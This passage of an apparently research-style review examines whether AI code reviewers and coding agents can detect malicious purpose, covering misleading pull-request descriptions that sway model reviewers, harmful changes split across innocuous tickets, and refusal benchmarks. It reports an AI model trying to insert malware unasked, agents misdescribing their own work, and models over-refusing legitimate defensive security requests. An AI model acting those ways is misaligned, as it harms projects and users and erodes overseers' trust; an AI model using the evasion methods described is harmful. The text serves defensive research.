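A reviewer needs some idea of what a change should do in order to notice anything out of place. A network connection is ordinary in a crash reporter but alarming in a spelling correction, and the reviewer usually relies on the description to know what kind of change to expect. But the person who wrote the code normally wrote the description too, so an attacker can choose the explanation that the reviewer checks the code against.

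### Comparing the description with the code

CHABADA, a system from 2014, made this kind of comparison for phone apps. It grouped apps by the topics of their descriptions and then looked for apps that behaved unusually for their group. The review *Android Security using NLP Techniques* (2021) gives the example of location: a weather app has an obvious use for it, but a calendar might not. *Revisiting Android App Categorization* (2023) explains that the system learned each group's normal behaviour from benign apps alone and flagged any new app that didn't fit. In principle, it could therefore catch attacks that nobody had seen before.

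CHABADA caught 56% of the malicious apps in one test. *A First Look at Android Applications in Google Play related to Covid-19* (2020) later applied the same method to 78 apps and flagged 12, but most were false alarms that differed from their group in harmless ways, such as how they used the phone's vibration. Missing a malicious app is the more important error here, because most crash reporters send data to a server, so one that stole data could look normal for its group.

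A pull request rarely has a large group of similar changes to compare it with, so recent studies compare each description with its own diff. This can reveal false claims about what the code does, as well as behaviour that the description does not disclose. Undisclosed behaviour includes hidden features, but also many harmless details, because no honest developer describes every line.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for mismatches in 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. They gave each one a score:

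s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × files + 0.3 × task

Here "scope" measures whether the description's length suits the size of the change. "Files" measures whether the kinds of file it mentions are the ones that changed, and "task" measures whether its wording fits the type of work. In total, 406 pull requests (1.7%) scored below the threshold for a serious mismatch. The researchers also classified 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. About 45% claimed changes that the code didn't contain, and 22% understated what the change did.

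Most of these mismatches look like plain errors. GitHub Copilot produced 234 of the 406, most often by describing work it hadn't done. Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the badly mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others. This gap may partly reflect reviewers noticing false descriptions and distrusting the changes, but without Copilot the figures are about 62% and 83%. Some of Copilot's pull requests were probably unfinished, and maintainers would have rejected those even with accurate descriptions. The score is also too coarse to find a hidden feature, since one undisclosed field in a crash report would barely change it.

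A language model can compare meanings instead. In *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 52,127 diffs, each paired with a commit message, the short note a developer attaches to a saved step. Another model had made about 20,000 of the messages false, for instance by naming the wrong file, inventing an extra change or giving a false purpose. On average, the six models caught about 64% of the false messages and wrongly flagged about 14% of the true ones. (The paper swaps the labels on these two rates, as its own results for each type of mismatch show.) If 2% of a project's messages were false, a model with these rates would raise roughly 11 false alarms for every false message it caught.

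False purposes were the hardest to catch. With a plain prompt, the models caught between 16% and 67% of them. Kimi K2, the best of the six at this, improved from 67% to 82% when prompted to reason step by step like a human reviewer, but the share of true messages it wrongly flagged also rose, from 17% to 22%. Omitted changes are the closest match to a hidden feature. The models caught between 26% and 85% of these, although the test had only 176 examples.

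In one example, a developer had removed a debugging line from Apache Doris, a database, to fix a bug. The altered message described the removal accurately but gave its purpose as better monitoring. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b accepted the message with all four prompts. Nothing in the diff contradicted the false purpose, so the model had little basis for rejecting it. Zhang and colleagues say that a commit's purpose can be impossible to infer from the diff alone. Newer models would probably do better on most of the test, but they still can't determine a commit's purpose when the diff lacks the necessary information.

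### True but incomplete

In the event-stream attack, the commit message matched the code, though Zhang and colleagues also cite the attack as a case where it didn't. *Anomalicious* (Gonzalez, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) reproduces the message on the September 2018 commit as "add flat map", which is what the commit did. Comparing the message with the diff would have found nothing wrong. The contributor had concealed why event-stream needed the new package.

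Vague wording causes a similar problem. "Sends diagnostic details after a crash" describes a crash reporter that sends an error code, and arguably also one that sends the names of the user's recent files. If the author has to list each field and name the server that receives it, a reviewer can check every item against the code. A field missing from the list is then hard to explain as loose wording, though it could still be a mistake. Comparing descriptions with code therefore probably works best in projects that require specific descriptions.

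Descriptions are still too useful to ignore, because the analysts' explanations in the IntelGuard paper often depended on knowing what a package was for.

### How reassurance changes a model's verdict

A description can also change how a model reads the code. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, measured this with 250 pairs of files from real projects. One file in each pair had a known vulnerability and the other had the repair. Three vulnerable files were missing their contents, leaving 497 files. The researchers asked six models whether each file was vulnerable, wording the question five ways. One version was neutral, two suggested or asserted that the code had a flaw, and two suggested or asserted that it was secure.

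The table compares the neutral question with the strongest reassurance, which told the model that the code was free of specific types of flaw.

| Model | Vulnerable files flagged: neutral | Vulnerable files flagged: reassured | Repaired files flagged: neutral | Repaired files flagged: reassured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
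| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

Detection fell by 16 to 94 percentage points in five of the models and by 6.9 points in Opus 4.5. GPT-4o-mini lost about 96% of its original detections.

But false alarms fell too. With the neutral question, most of the models flagged nearly every file, repaired or not, so their high detection rates meant little. Reassurance mainly made them less willing to flag anything. The gap between the detection and false alarm rates, which measures how well a model separates vulnerable files from repaired ones, widened in all six models, slightly in some and substantially in others. The false alarm rates are upper limits, since about a quarter of the flags the researchers examined on repaired files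 pointed to other, real bugs.

Alexopoulos and colleagues also checked whether a model that flagged a vulnerable file had found the right flaw. Opus 4.5 had done so in 54.0% of its detections with the neutral question and 61.5% with reassurance. Given its detection rates, that works out to about 52% of all vulnerable files with the neutral question and 55% with reassurance. The same calculation for Sonnet 4.5 gives 41% and 44%. For these two models, reassurance seems to have removed mostly detections that identified the wrong flaw. But GPT-4o-mini found the right flaw in only 8 of the 247 vulnerable files when reassured.

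This is still a serious weakness in a reviewing agent. If a contributor's words can make the agent less likely to flag a change, an attacker can use them to get a more lenient review.

The experiment differs from a review of a disguised feature. The reassurance was part of the question, and a model may give that more weight than a claim in a stranger's pull request. A milder suggestion that the code was secure lowered detection by less than two points in four of the models, but by 23 points in GPT-4o-mini and 54 in Haiku. Four of the models were small or old when the study appeared, and newer models have since overtaken the other two. The flaws were known vulnerabilities, which a reviewer can find in the code whatever the author's reasons were. A data-stealing crash reporter may contain no such flaw, so its reviewer has less evidence to weigh against a reassuring description.

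### Hiding the description

Misleading descriptions, commit messages and comments also led two deployed review tools, Claude Code and CodeRabbit, to approve changes that brought back known vulnerabilities. Alexopoulos and colleagues then hid the descriptions of 32 of these approved changes from the tools. Claude Code now caught 12 of its 17 changes, but CodeRabbit caught only 4 of its 15. Hiding the commit messages and code comments as well restored detection in 12 of the other 16. The last four changes had also passed with a neutral description, so misleading text doesn't explain those failures.

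A less drastic remedy is to tell the model how to treat the description. An earlier version of the study reported that hiding text and giving explicit instructions for the analysis could recover most of the missed detections, but with some loss of review efficiency. It's unclear how much the instructions would help alone. Alexopoulos and colleagues cite other research that found prompts were not enough to correct similar biases.

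Some misleading descriptions made the tools more suspicious. Simple claims of expertise or correctness gave an attacker almost no advantage over a neutral description. In one review, Claude Code wrote that "security engineers would not need to assert their credentials in code comments". It also accepted one harmful change with a neutral description but rejected the same change when it was described as adding a protection, because the code removed that protection. Without the description, the tool could not have noticed this contradiction.

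### The contributor's record

A contributor's record, like a description, is useful context that an attacker can influence. Practitioners at a software security meeting said that it's very hard to judge intent from a single commit and that a reviewer may need to know the contributor's past (*S3C2 Summit 2025-09*, 2026). At a meeting a year earlier, participants proposed tracking developers' reputations as one more signal (*S3C2 Summit 2024-09*, 2025).

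Anomalicious, the tool that Gonzalez and colleagues built, judges commits without reading the code. It applies up to seven rules. They cover, for example, whether the commit changes sensitive files such as build settings, whether it is unusually large for its author, and whether the author has worked on those files before. Another rule asks whether the author is trusted, based on factors such as the account's age, the number of earlier commits and the share of pull requests the project has rejected. The tool flags a commit if

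rules broken / rules that apply ≥ t,

where t is a threshold that the project chooses.

Anomalicious flagged the known malicious commit in eight of 15 projects. The seven commits it missed all had authors it had classed as trusted. It also classed the event-stream commit's author as trusted, but flagged that commit because it changed sensitive files and was unusual for its author. Thirteen of the 15 projects had the same malware, which spreads by altering developers' build files, so many of these authors were probably victims. Their good records may have been accurate but were not evidence that the code was safe.

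The tool raised few alarms in ordinary use, flagging under 5% of commits in 99 of 100 other projects. However, a commit had to break half of the rules to be flagged in that experiment, compared with a third in the test on malicious commits. The event-stream commit broke a third of the rules, so the higher threshold would have missed it.

In *Beneath the Mask*, Nealon (2025) based two searches on the behaviour of Jia Tan, the account behind the XZ backdoor, and ran them on about 2,000 contributors to 20 projects. One looked for fairly new contributors who had merged their own work without review. The other looked for people who had written a large share of a project's commits in a short part of its history. Each search returned Jia Tan and three legitimate contributors.

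Cutting 2,000 names to four makes it practical to investigate each person. But Nealon chose the criteria with Jia Tan's record in view, so it's unclear how well they would find a different attacker. One legitimate contributor started merging unreviewed work after two months, sooner than Jia Tan, who took ten. That person had taken over the project after meeting the previous maintainer, which no one could have learned from contribution data alone. If the searches wrongly flagged people at the same rate among a million contributors, each search would put about 1,500 innocent people under suspicion.

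An attacker can also earn a good record, as Jia Tan did. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) counts only eight malicious commits in the XZ attack. AI agents have made it quicker to build a busy history. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes an agent called Kai Gritun, whose account was created on 1 February 2026 and opened 103 pull requests across 95 projects in two weeks. Some projects accepted its contributions, and it cited them in emails asking maintainers for paid work. There's no indication that its code was malicious, but a long list of accepted changes is now weaker evidence of commitment than it was. An attacker who steals an established account gets its history at once.

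Relying on records is also unfair to honest newcomers, who have little record to show. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) reports that some projects now accept contributions only by invitation and that others are building reputation scores. It acknowledges that restrictions can fall hardest on first-time contributors acting in good faith, and says GitHub's own controls are optional for that reason. Nealon adds that people can have legitimate reasons to use an alias or to have little presence elsewhere online.

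A contributor's record is probably more useful for deciding how much checking a change needs than for deciding whether to accept it. A new account that edits an updater could reasonably prompt a second review. Checking trusted contributors less carefully is riskier, because it gives an attacker a reason to earn that trust.

### Reading the code first

A reviewing agent could keep some of the benefits of a description by reading it after the code. It would first read the diff and the surrounding project, without the description, commit messages or comments, and list what the change does, what data it handles and where that data goes. Then it would read the description and look for items on its list that the author had omitted or described wrongly.

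The main advantage is that the agent would record the crash reporter's extra field before anyone could explain it away. Alexopoulos and colleagues' results support the first step, since hiding the text restored detection wherever misleading text had caused the failure. They tested only removing the text, so the benefit of showing it later is a guess.

Reading the code first would take more time and computing, and hiding comments would remove honest explanations of difficult code. This approach might also produce many more false alarms. With the neutral question, five of the six models flagged at least 88% of the repaired files. Those were whole files, so the rate for diffs could be quite different. The tests on the deployed tools included only harmful changes, so they don't show how many honest changes the tools would reject without a description.

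In the second step, the agent might also read a plausible explanation and drop a correct finding from the first, as Demir nearly did with the myNetwork pull request. To guard against this, the agent could add concerns based on the description but drop one only when it can confirm the explanation elsewhere, for example in a contract with the company that receives the crash reports. An earlier discussion of the problem can help too. Gonzalez and colleagues examined 34 flagged commits in Angular.js, a popular web framework. Half referred to an issue or an accepted pull request, which the researchers found very helpful for understanding intent. But an attacker may control several accounts, as probably happened at XZ, so a discussion among strangers is weaker confirmation than a contract.

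An agent that follows both steps would still miss some hidden purposes. Suppose an honest team and a dishonest team each build a crash reporter that sends the same fields to the team's own server, and both describe it accurately. The agent will produce the same list for each and find no mismatch. The teams would differ in what they do with the data afterwards.

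## Can a coding agent recognise a harmful purpose in what it is asked to build?

A coding agent has less evidence than a reviewing agent, because it has to decide before the code exists. But it writes the code, so it can choose a safer way to build a feature or leave out a doubtful part.

How much a coding agent can learn about a request's purpose depends on how openly the requester states it. Researchers have tested explicit requests for malware far more often than requests whose purpose is unclear or whose harmful aim is spread over several tickets.

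### What refusal tests measure

Refusal tests count how often a model declines prompts that ask for malicious software. Young and Moody reviewed thirteen collections of such prompts, released between 2023 and 2025, and concluded that refusal rates from different collections can't be compared.

One reason is that some prompts ask for working code and others for knowledge. A model might refuse to write a keylogger, which records what someone types, but agree to explain how one works. For *Code as a Weapon* (2026), Young and Moody pooled 6,675 prompts from eight collections and had five language models classify each prompt by majority vote. The models classed 4,748 as requests for code and 1,923 as requests for knowledge.

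A model that refuses 90% of requests for knowledge but only 40% of requests for code would refuse about 54% of the pooled prompts and 40% of those in RMCBench, a 2024 collection that asks only for code. The lower figure is more relevant to a coding agent. The gap in this example is realistic, since Young and Moody mention an unpublished test in which thirteen coding models all refused requests for knowledge more often than matching requests for code, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. This seems the wrong way round because, as they argue in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), malicious code is ready to run, while an attacker still has to work out how to apply knowledge.

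What counts as a good response also differs between the collections. Scam2Prompt contains 1,559 ordinary developer requests, chosen because all four of the 2024 models used to build the collection answered them with code that linked to scam websites. Seven models from 2025 did the same in 12.7% to 43.8% of cases. Nothing in these requests calls for harm, so a model should write the code without the link. A high refusal rate would therefore be a failure on this collection, although it would be a success on most of the others.

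Deciding what counts as a refusal can be difficult. None of the thirteen collections reports how well independent annotators agreed on its refusal labels, so a vague answer might count as a refusal in one test and as help in another. In newer systems, the refusal may also not come from the model. In *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of security tasks that could serve attackers or defenders, a filter sometimes stopped Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and passed the task to an older model, which the researchers counted as a refusal. They recorded refusals separately for each phase of a task and didn't set a single correct threshold for when a model should refuse.

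Few of these tests include supply-chain attacks. Young and Moody sorted the thirteen collections' prompts into 22 categories of malicious software. Six categories, including backdoors, data theft and ransomware, each appear in at least seven collections. Supply-chain attacks appear in only two, RedCode and ASTRA, and ASTRA contributes only about 60 prompts. Even those prompts may be a poor test of how a model handles deceptive tickets, because asking a model for a supply-chain attack is different from giving it an ordinary-looking task that forms part of one.

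### Refusal rates then and now

Early models often wrote malware when asked. In the RMCBench study of 2024, eleven models refused 28.71% of prompts on average. They refused 40.36% of requests that described the malware in words, but only 11.52% of those that supplied code to complete or translate. In the MalwareBench study of 2025, 29 models refused 60.93% of plain requests and 39.92% of requests with wording added to get around safeguards.

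Those models are obsolete, so their refusal rates are mainly of historical interest. The difference between words and code may still be worth retesting, because a coding agent mostly works on code that someone else wrote.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, describe much higher refusal rates. A third-party summary of the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, titled *Claude Code* after Anthropic's coding tool, gives results from tests in that tool:

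| Model | Malicious tasks refused | Dual-use and benign tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 96.72% | 92.75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.94% | 97.47% |

Mythos Preview let through about a sixth as many malicious tasks as Sonnet 4.6, but left nearly three times as many legitimate ones undone. The conditions differed slightly, because Sonnet 4.6 had an extra reminder in its instructions. Some of the uncompleted tasks may also have been failed attempts rather than refusals.

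In June, Anthropic reported the same trade-off in Claude Sonnet 5, which refused malicious cyber requests in Claude Code "much more reliably" than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. In conversations about potentially harmful requests, Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns earlier, for instance by asking what a requested item was for before starting work. Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding safety tests. It reported that Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models and still helped with dual-use and benign security tasks.

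These models now refuse most of the malicious coding tasks that their developer gives them. But a single refusal rate for all these tasks doesn't separate openly harmful requests from disguised ones, or measure what a model will do on its own initiative. During AISI's test, Mythos 5 tried to put malware into myNetwork, although nobody had asked it to attack that project.

### One request, two possible purposes

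*BlueCodeAgent* (Guo, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that screens coding requests before a model carries them out. One request, labelled malicious in the test set, asks for a Python program that encodes a file and displays a window requiring a password.

A model started writing the program when it had no safety instructions. When the researchers told it not to write malicious code, it reasoned that the request was for a secure encryption tool and went ahead. It also went ahead when they listed threats to avoid, including ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay.

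The model's interpretation was reasonable. Many people want to protect their tax records or medical letters with a password, and ordinary software lets them. Ransomware has to lock someone else's files and keep the key from them, but the request mentions neither. The researchers began with openly malicious requests and had an automated system reword them so that models would refuse them less often. The original request may have had an obvious harmful aim that the rewording removed.

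Whether anyone could recover the label from the words is partly a question of probability. By Bayes' rule,

odds of malice after reading = odds before reading × P(these words | malicious) / P(these words | honest).

Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask for a file-encryption program plans to extort money with it, and such people are five times as likely as honest users to use a particular wording. Seeing that wording raises the chance that the requester is malicious to only about one in 200. A better model could estimate more accurately how much likelier malicious users are to use a given wording, but if both groups use it equally often, the wording provides no evidence of the requester's purpose.

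BlueCodeAgent did reject the request. It retrieved similar examples from its library and had a model summarise them as principles for telling malicious requests from benign ones. These principles treated combining encoding with password protection as a sign of concealment, and the lack of a stated reason as a sign of misuse. They described benign requests as small exercises without security features. By these standards, an encrypted backup program would look malicious, and so would many ordinary tickets that give no reason for a feature.

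The system still had F1 scores of 0.99 and 1.00 on two sets of malicious requests. However, the safe requests in those tests came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. A system could score well by flagging any request that mentions files, networks or passwords, since the malicious requests do and the exercises mostly don't.

The same researchers also tested whether BlueCodeAgent could distinguish vulnerable code from repaired code, which are much more closely matched. It scored 0.68 using GPT-4o and 0.77 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the main model. Flagging all 280 samples, half of them vulnerable and half repaired, would have scored 0.67. Finding vulnerabilities is a different task from judging requests, so the choice of safe examples probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But a near-perfect score on malicious requests would mean more if the safe requests included password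 managers, backup tools and other programs that do similar things to malware for honest reasons.

Some requests contain useful evidence of their purpose. The suspicious crash reporter described earlier was meant to collect the names of recent files and send them to an address with no named owner. A coding agent could notice that those details don't fit the stated job. To judge the file-encryption program, the agent would need to know whose files the program will encrypt and who will hold the password.

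### When defenders sound like attackers

A model that treats every doubtful request as malicious will turn away people doing legitimate security work. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured this error using 2,390 prompts from defenders in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a sanctioned event in which student teams protect working computer systems against professional attackers.

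The three models in the study refused 291 of the prompts, or 12.2%. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3. "Refusal" here includes answers too general to be useful, so the rate of outright refusals was probably lower.

Models refused 30.5% of prompts containing attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. Refusals were also concentrated in some of the most important defensive jobs. The models refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, but none about reading system logs.

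Campbell and colleagues sorted real prompts by keyword rather than writing matched pairs, so the prompts with attack vocabulary may also have asked for more sensitive help, although the researchers describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning. Their own analysis suggests that vocabulary only partly explains the refusals. They trained classifiers to predict refusals and measured them by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen refused prompt higher than a randomly chosen accepted one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Attack vocabulary and claims of authorisation together gave an AUC of only 0.572, while embeddings of the whole prompt gave 0.827.

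The models therefore seem to have responded to a request's general resemblance to harmful material. This is more sophisticated than matching keywords, but it doesn't identify intent, because an attacker and a defender may both need to know how the same malware survives a restart.

Telling the models about the legitimate setting didn't help. They refused 21.8% of prompts in which the user claimed to be authorised, for instance by mentioning the competition or the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. The models may have learned that attackers often make such claims, or students may have mentioned their authorisation mainly when asking for something sensitive.

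When Campbell and colleagues removed the claims of authorisation from refused prompts, the refusal rate for the same set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, which suggests that the claims caused some of the refusals. But if the researchers changed only the refused prompts, the rate could not have risen, and some of those prompts might have been accepted on a second try anyway. Resending the original prompts as well would have shown how much of the fall was due to the wording.

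Some of the comparisons also use small groups of prompts. The published rates imply that roughly 120 prompts contained attack vocabulary and roughly 135 claimed authorisation. Only about ten did both, so the 50% refusal rate for those prompts is very uncertain.

All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently to claims of authorisation. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) found that agents' refusals depended almost entirely on the wording of the request and that signs of authorisation could make them more willing to help. Sonnet 5's higher rate of mistaken refusals suggests that refusing legitimate work is still a problem, even if claims of authorisation no longer have the same effect.

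A claim of authorisation that an agent cannot check should probably have little effect on its decision in either direction, because honest security workers and attackers can both type it. The 2024 models apparently treated such claims as a warning sign, while the reviewing models in the framing experiment became more lenient when told that code was secure.

### A harmful result spread over several tickets

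An attacker may not need to write a single suspicious ticket. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) considers someone who can add tasks to a company's ticket system, such as a dishonest employee or an outsider using a stolen account. It contains 199 sequences of three tickets for web applications. Each ticket reads like routine work, but completing all three can leave the application with a vulnerability.

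Nine coding agents worked through the sequences, starting a new session for each ticket so that they could see the code written so far but not the earlier requests. The researchers then ran the finished application and tried to exploit it automatically, which is more objective than asking a person or another model whether the code looks dangerous. They checked 100 of the successful exploits by hand and confirmed all of them.

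The agents produced exploitable applications in 53% to 86% of cases. They refused only twice in about 5,400 tickets, both times in the same sequence. Steinberg and Gal also asked four of the agents directly for the complete change, and repeated the three-ticket test while preserving the agent's memory of the conversation.

| Coding agent | Exploitable: three separate sessions | Exploitable: memory kept | Exploitable: direct request |
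|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 86% | 63% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 60% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59% | 43% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53% | 43% | 2% |

With direct requests, exploitable results fell to between 0% and 20.4%. The Claude models refused 78% to 89% of the direct requests, while the OpenAI models more often wrote a safer version of the feature. Refusing and writing safer versions were both much less effective as protections when the work was split into pieces.

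The comparison may exaggerate the effect of splitting the work. Steinberg and Gal describe the direct requests as ordinary engineering tickets that explained what to build. Yet in one refusal they quote, Opus 4.6 wrote that the request "explicitly asks me to introduce a security vulnerability", and other quoted refusals contain similar objections. If the direct requests disclosed the flaw, they gave the agents a reason to refuse that the separate tickets didn't, regardless of how many tickets there were.

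The direct test may also have been smaller than the main one, using only part of the collection. Its nonzero rates of 1.9%, 9.3% and 20.4% correspond to 1, 5 and 11 cases out of 54, and no whole number of cases out of 199 gives 1.9%. The difference between the two conditions is still large.

The published figures imply that keeping the agent's memory closed between 4% and 35% of the gap between separate tickets and direct requests for the four agents with results in both conditions. Steinberg and Gal give a higher figure, about half, in the paper's summary. GPT-5.3's rate fell by 22.6 percentage points, out of a gap of 65.5 points. GPT-5.4's rate fell by only two points, and the rates for the Gemini and Kimi agents barely changed.

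One possible explanation is that remembering earlier tickets doesn't make an agent reconsider them. By the time it receives the third, it has already completed the first two. The test also didn't tell agents to look for risks across the whole sequence. Steinberg and Gal cite earlier research in which a separate monitor read a series of requests and detected about 93% of attacks split across them. They note that users in the earlier studies had expressed harmful intent, so the monitor may have had clearer evidence than these tickets provide.

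### Reviewing the combined change

A reviewer who sees the work from all three tickets together has a better chance of finding the flaw. Steinberg and Gal gave the combined diffs to ten reviewing models and told them to act like senior engineers doing a normal review. On average, the models approved 24.8% of the exploitable changes, ranging from 9.5% for the best model to 38.2% for the worst. With access to the whole codebase, the average approval rate fell to 16.4%.

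Changing the instructions made more difference for most of the reviewers that Steinberg and Gal tested with both sets of instructions. They told five models to review the changes as security specialists looking for ways to attack the application, and to name a specific type of flaw before rejecting a change. With these instructions, the models' miss rates ranged from 3.0% to 17.6%. Sonnet 4.6's miss rate fell from 21.6% to 3.0%, while GPT-5.4's fell only from 27.6% to 17.6%. A similar instruction helped the human reviewers in *Less Is More*.

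Gemma 4 E4B, a small model that anyone can download, missed 11.6% of the flaws, down from about 60%. Each review cost about a tenth of a cent. The model also flagged 4.6% of 608 real pull requests from GitHub. If one change in 1,000 contained a flaw like those in the test, it would raise about 52 false alarms for each flaw it caught. That might be acceptable if a stronger model checked the alarms, but it would be a nuisance for a maintainer working alone.

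The improvement could be smaller on other code. Steinberg and Gal say they curated the sequences against reviewers with neutral instructions. If this means they favoured sequences that such reviewers missed, almost any new instructions would have looked better. They also say reviewers' results did not influence the selection, so it's hard to tell how large this effect was. They didn't test an attacker who knew about the security-focused instructions and adapted to them.

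### Secure engineering or reading intent?

The three-ticket test may not measure whether an agent can recognise a harmful purpose. An honest team could write the same three tickets and create the vulnerability by accident, so the agent couldn't tell from the tickets whether the team was honest.

People also had trouble finding anything suspicious. Steinberg and Gal showed the tickets from 21 sequences to five outside programmers and asked them to flag anything that looked like part of a malicious request. At least 80% of the ratings were non-suspicious. The researchers had chosen the sequences that reviewing models missed most often, so the other sequences may contain clearer warning signs. But for these 21, it would be unfair to say the coding agents overlooked an obvious motive.

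The successful cases also look more like good engineering than suspicion. Opus 4.6 produced a secure application in 93 of the 199 sequences, although the agents almost never refused. It could do this by writing a safer version of the requested feature, without judging whether the ticket's author was honest. Semgrep, a tool that checks code against fixed rules and uses no information about the requester, flagged 87 of the 199 combined changes in the researchers' reference versions.

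In Young and Moody's terms, MOSAIC-Bench assumes a deliberate attacker, as a refusal test does, but scores the result like a vulnerability test. The near-absence of refusals is not very informative, because if the tickets contain no evidence of malice, refusing them would mean refusing honest work that looks the same. It is more worrying that the agents built so many exploitable applications, because an attacker can benefit from an insecure feature whether or not the agent could have recognised the attack.

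A better test of whether agents can recognise intent would include honest sequences with similar functions and some evidence that distinguished them from the malicious ones. It could then measure whether agents noticed the evidence and how often they wrongly suspected the honest teams. MOSAIC-Bench has no such comparison for its coding agents.

Secure engineering can prevent an attacker from exploiting a flaw, but a crash reporter built to steal data may not have one. If the ticket specifies a list of recent files and an upload to a particular server, a carefully written program will collect the list and send it securely to that server. Even if every automated attack on the program failed, the person who requested the feature would still receive the data.

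### Checking requests against a fixed boundary

Another approach is to decide in advance what kinds of change a program will allow. Dong, Tinnes and colleagues (2026, *User-Guided Evolution*) added such a system to Mailspring, an open-source e-mail program. Users describe a feature they want, and a coding agent adds it to their copy of the program. The agent that screens requests and the agent that writes the code both used GPT-6.1 Sol.

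The screening agent can read the program but can't change it. It compares each request with a boundary that sets out what an e-mail program should do and which parts of the code agents may alter. It can decline a request that is harmful, unrelated to e-mail or impossible to fulfil with the permitted changes. If essential information is missing, it asks the user before deciding.

Dong and colleagues tried 28 requests. Fifteen were popular suggestions from Mailspring's users, and eight were suggestions its maintainers had turned down. The researchers wrote the other five to test the boundary, asking for a weather display, a program to mine digital currency, a file server open to the internet, a way to switch off security checks, and a tool to send mass e-mails imitating a Microsoft login page.

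The system declined all five within 24 seconds. It didn't classify any of the 23 genuine requests as harmful or unrelated to e-mail, but it declined ten because they required changes to protected parts of the program. It accepted the other 13 and produced 12 working versions of the program, ten of which did everything the user asked for.

The user who requested imitation login pages said they wanted to see whether employees would fall for them. Companies do run such tests, so the explanation could have been true. If the agent's rules exclude tools for mass phishing, it doesn't have to decide whether to believe the user, but an honest security team has to find another program for the job.

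This experiment is too small to establish how reliable the screening is. With no misses in five attempts, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 45%. The same calculation for the 23 genuine requests gives an upper bound of about 12% on the rate of wrongly calling such requests harmful or unrelated to e-mail. More importantly, all five adversarial requests openly described a function that the boundary excluded, and none presented a harmful feature as an ordinary improvement to e-mail.

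The boundary also blocked five of the 15 popular suggestions, including the three with the most votes. These five accounted for 65% of all votes for the 15. Most of them needed changes to the component that synchronises mail with the server, which the researchers had protected because a mistake there could damage a user's mailbox.

In three cases, the agent accepted suggestions that the maintainers had rejected for reasons the written boundary didn't cover. One was a button to check for new mail, which the maintainers considered redundant because Mailspring already receives mail immediately. The button the agent built worked but had no visible effect. The mistake was harmless, but it shows that an agent can stay within its boundary and still lack information that a program's maintainers consider important.

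After accepting a request, the system checks which files the coding agent edits and which other software the new code tries to use. It also runs security checks and the program's full test suite. These controls can stop some harmful code even if the screening agent misunderstood the request. But Dong and colleagues acknowledge that code in the permitted area can use Mailspring's own functions for network requests and account data. A feature that sent usage reports might therefore pass the checks and still send private information. To prevent that, the boundary would have to specify what data the reports may contain and who may receive them.

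## What should an agent do when it cannot tell?

An agent may check a request thoroughly and still not know whether the requester is honest. It then has to choose a response that would be reasonable if the requester is honest and would limit the damage if not. The first thing to consider is the likelihood of malice, which is usually very low.

### How many alarms are real?

Malicious changes are so rare that even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. If π is the share of changes that are malicious, r is the detector's recall and f is its false positive rate, then

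precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

For f, we can use the false positive rate of 0.03% that Lamb and colleagues report for Datadog's system BewAIre, or about three false alarms a week across nearly 10,000 pull requests. Nobody knows what share of pull requests is malicious, so we assume one in 100,000. We also assume recall is 90%. A malicious change would then arrive about once every ten weeks. About 3% of alarms would be real, so security staff would investigate roughly 33 false alarms for every attack they caught.

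With a 10% false positive rate, like that of BewAIre's early prototypes, the same staff would face about 1,000 false alarms a week, and only about one alarm in 11,000 would be real. The table shows how the results differ if malicious changes are more common, still assuming 90% recall.

| Share of changes that are malicious (assumed) | Real alarms if f = 0.03% | Real alarms if f = 10% |
|---|---|---|
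| 1 in 1,000 | 75% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23% | 0.09% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 0.009% |

Better recall would barely change these percentages. In the bottom row, perfect recall would raise precision only from 2.9% to 3.2%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 5.7%. Recall still matters because it determines how many attacks get through.

Another organisation's code might set off more false alarms than Datadog's. The share of changes that are malicious also varies, and is probably much lower in a company's private code than in a popular public project that accepts changes from strangers.

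### How much suspicion is enough?

A 3% chance of malice may sound too low to act on, but that depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that a request is malicious, given everything the agent knows. Let c be the cost of disturbing a legitimate request, and L the loss that the agent avoids by disturbing a malicious one. The expected cost of intervening is (1 − p)c, and the expected benefit is pL. Intervening is worthwhile if

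pL > (1 − p)c, or equivalently p > c / (c + L).

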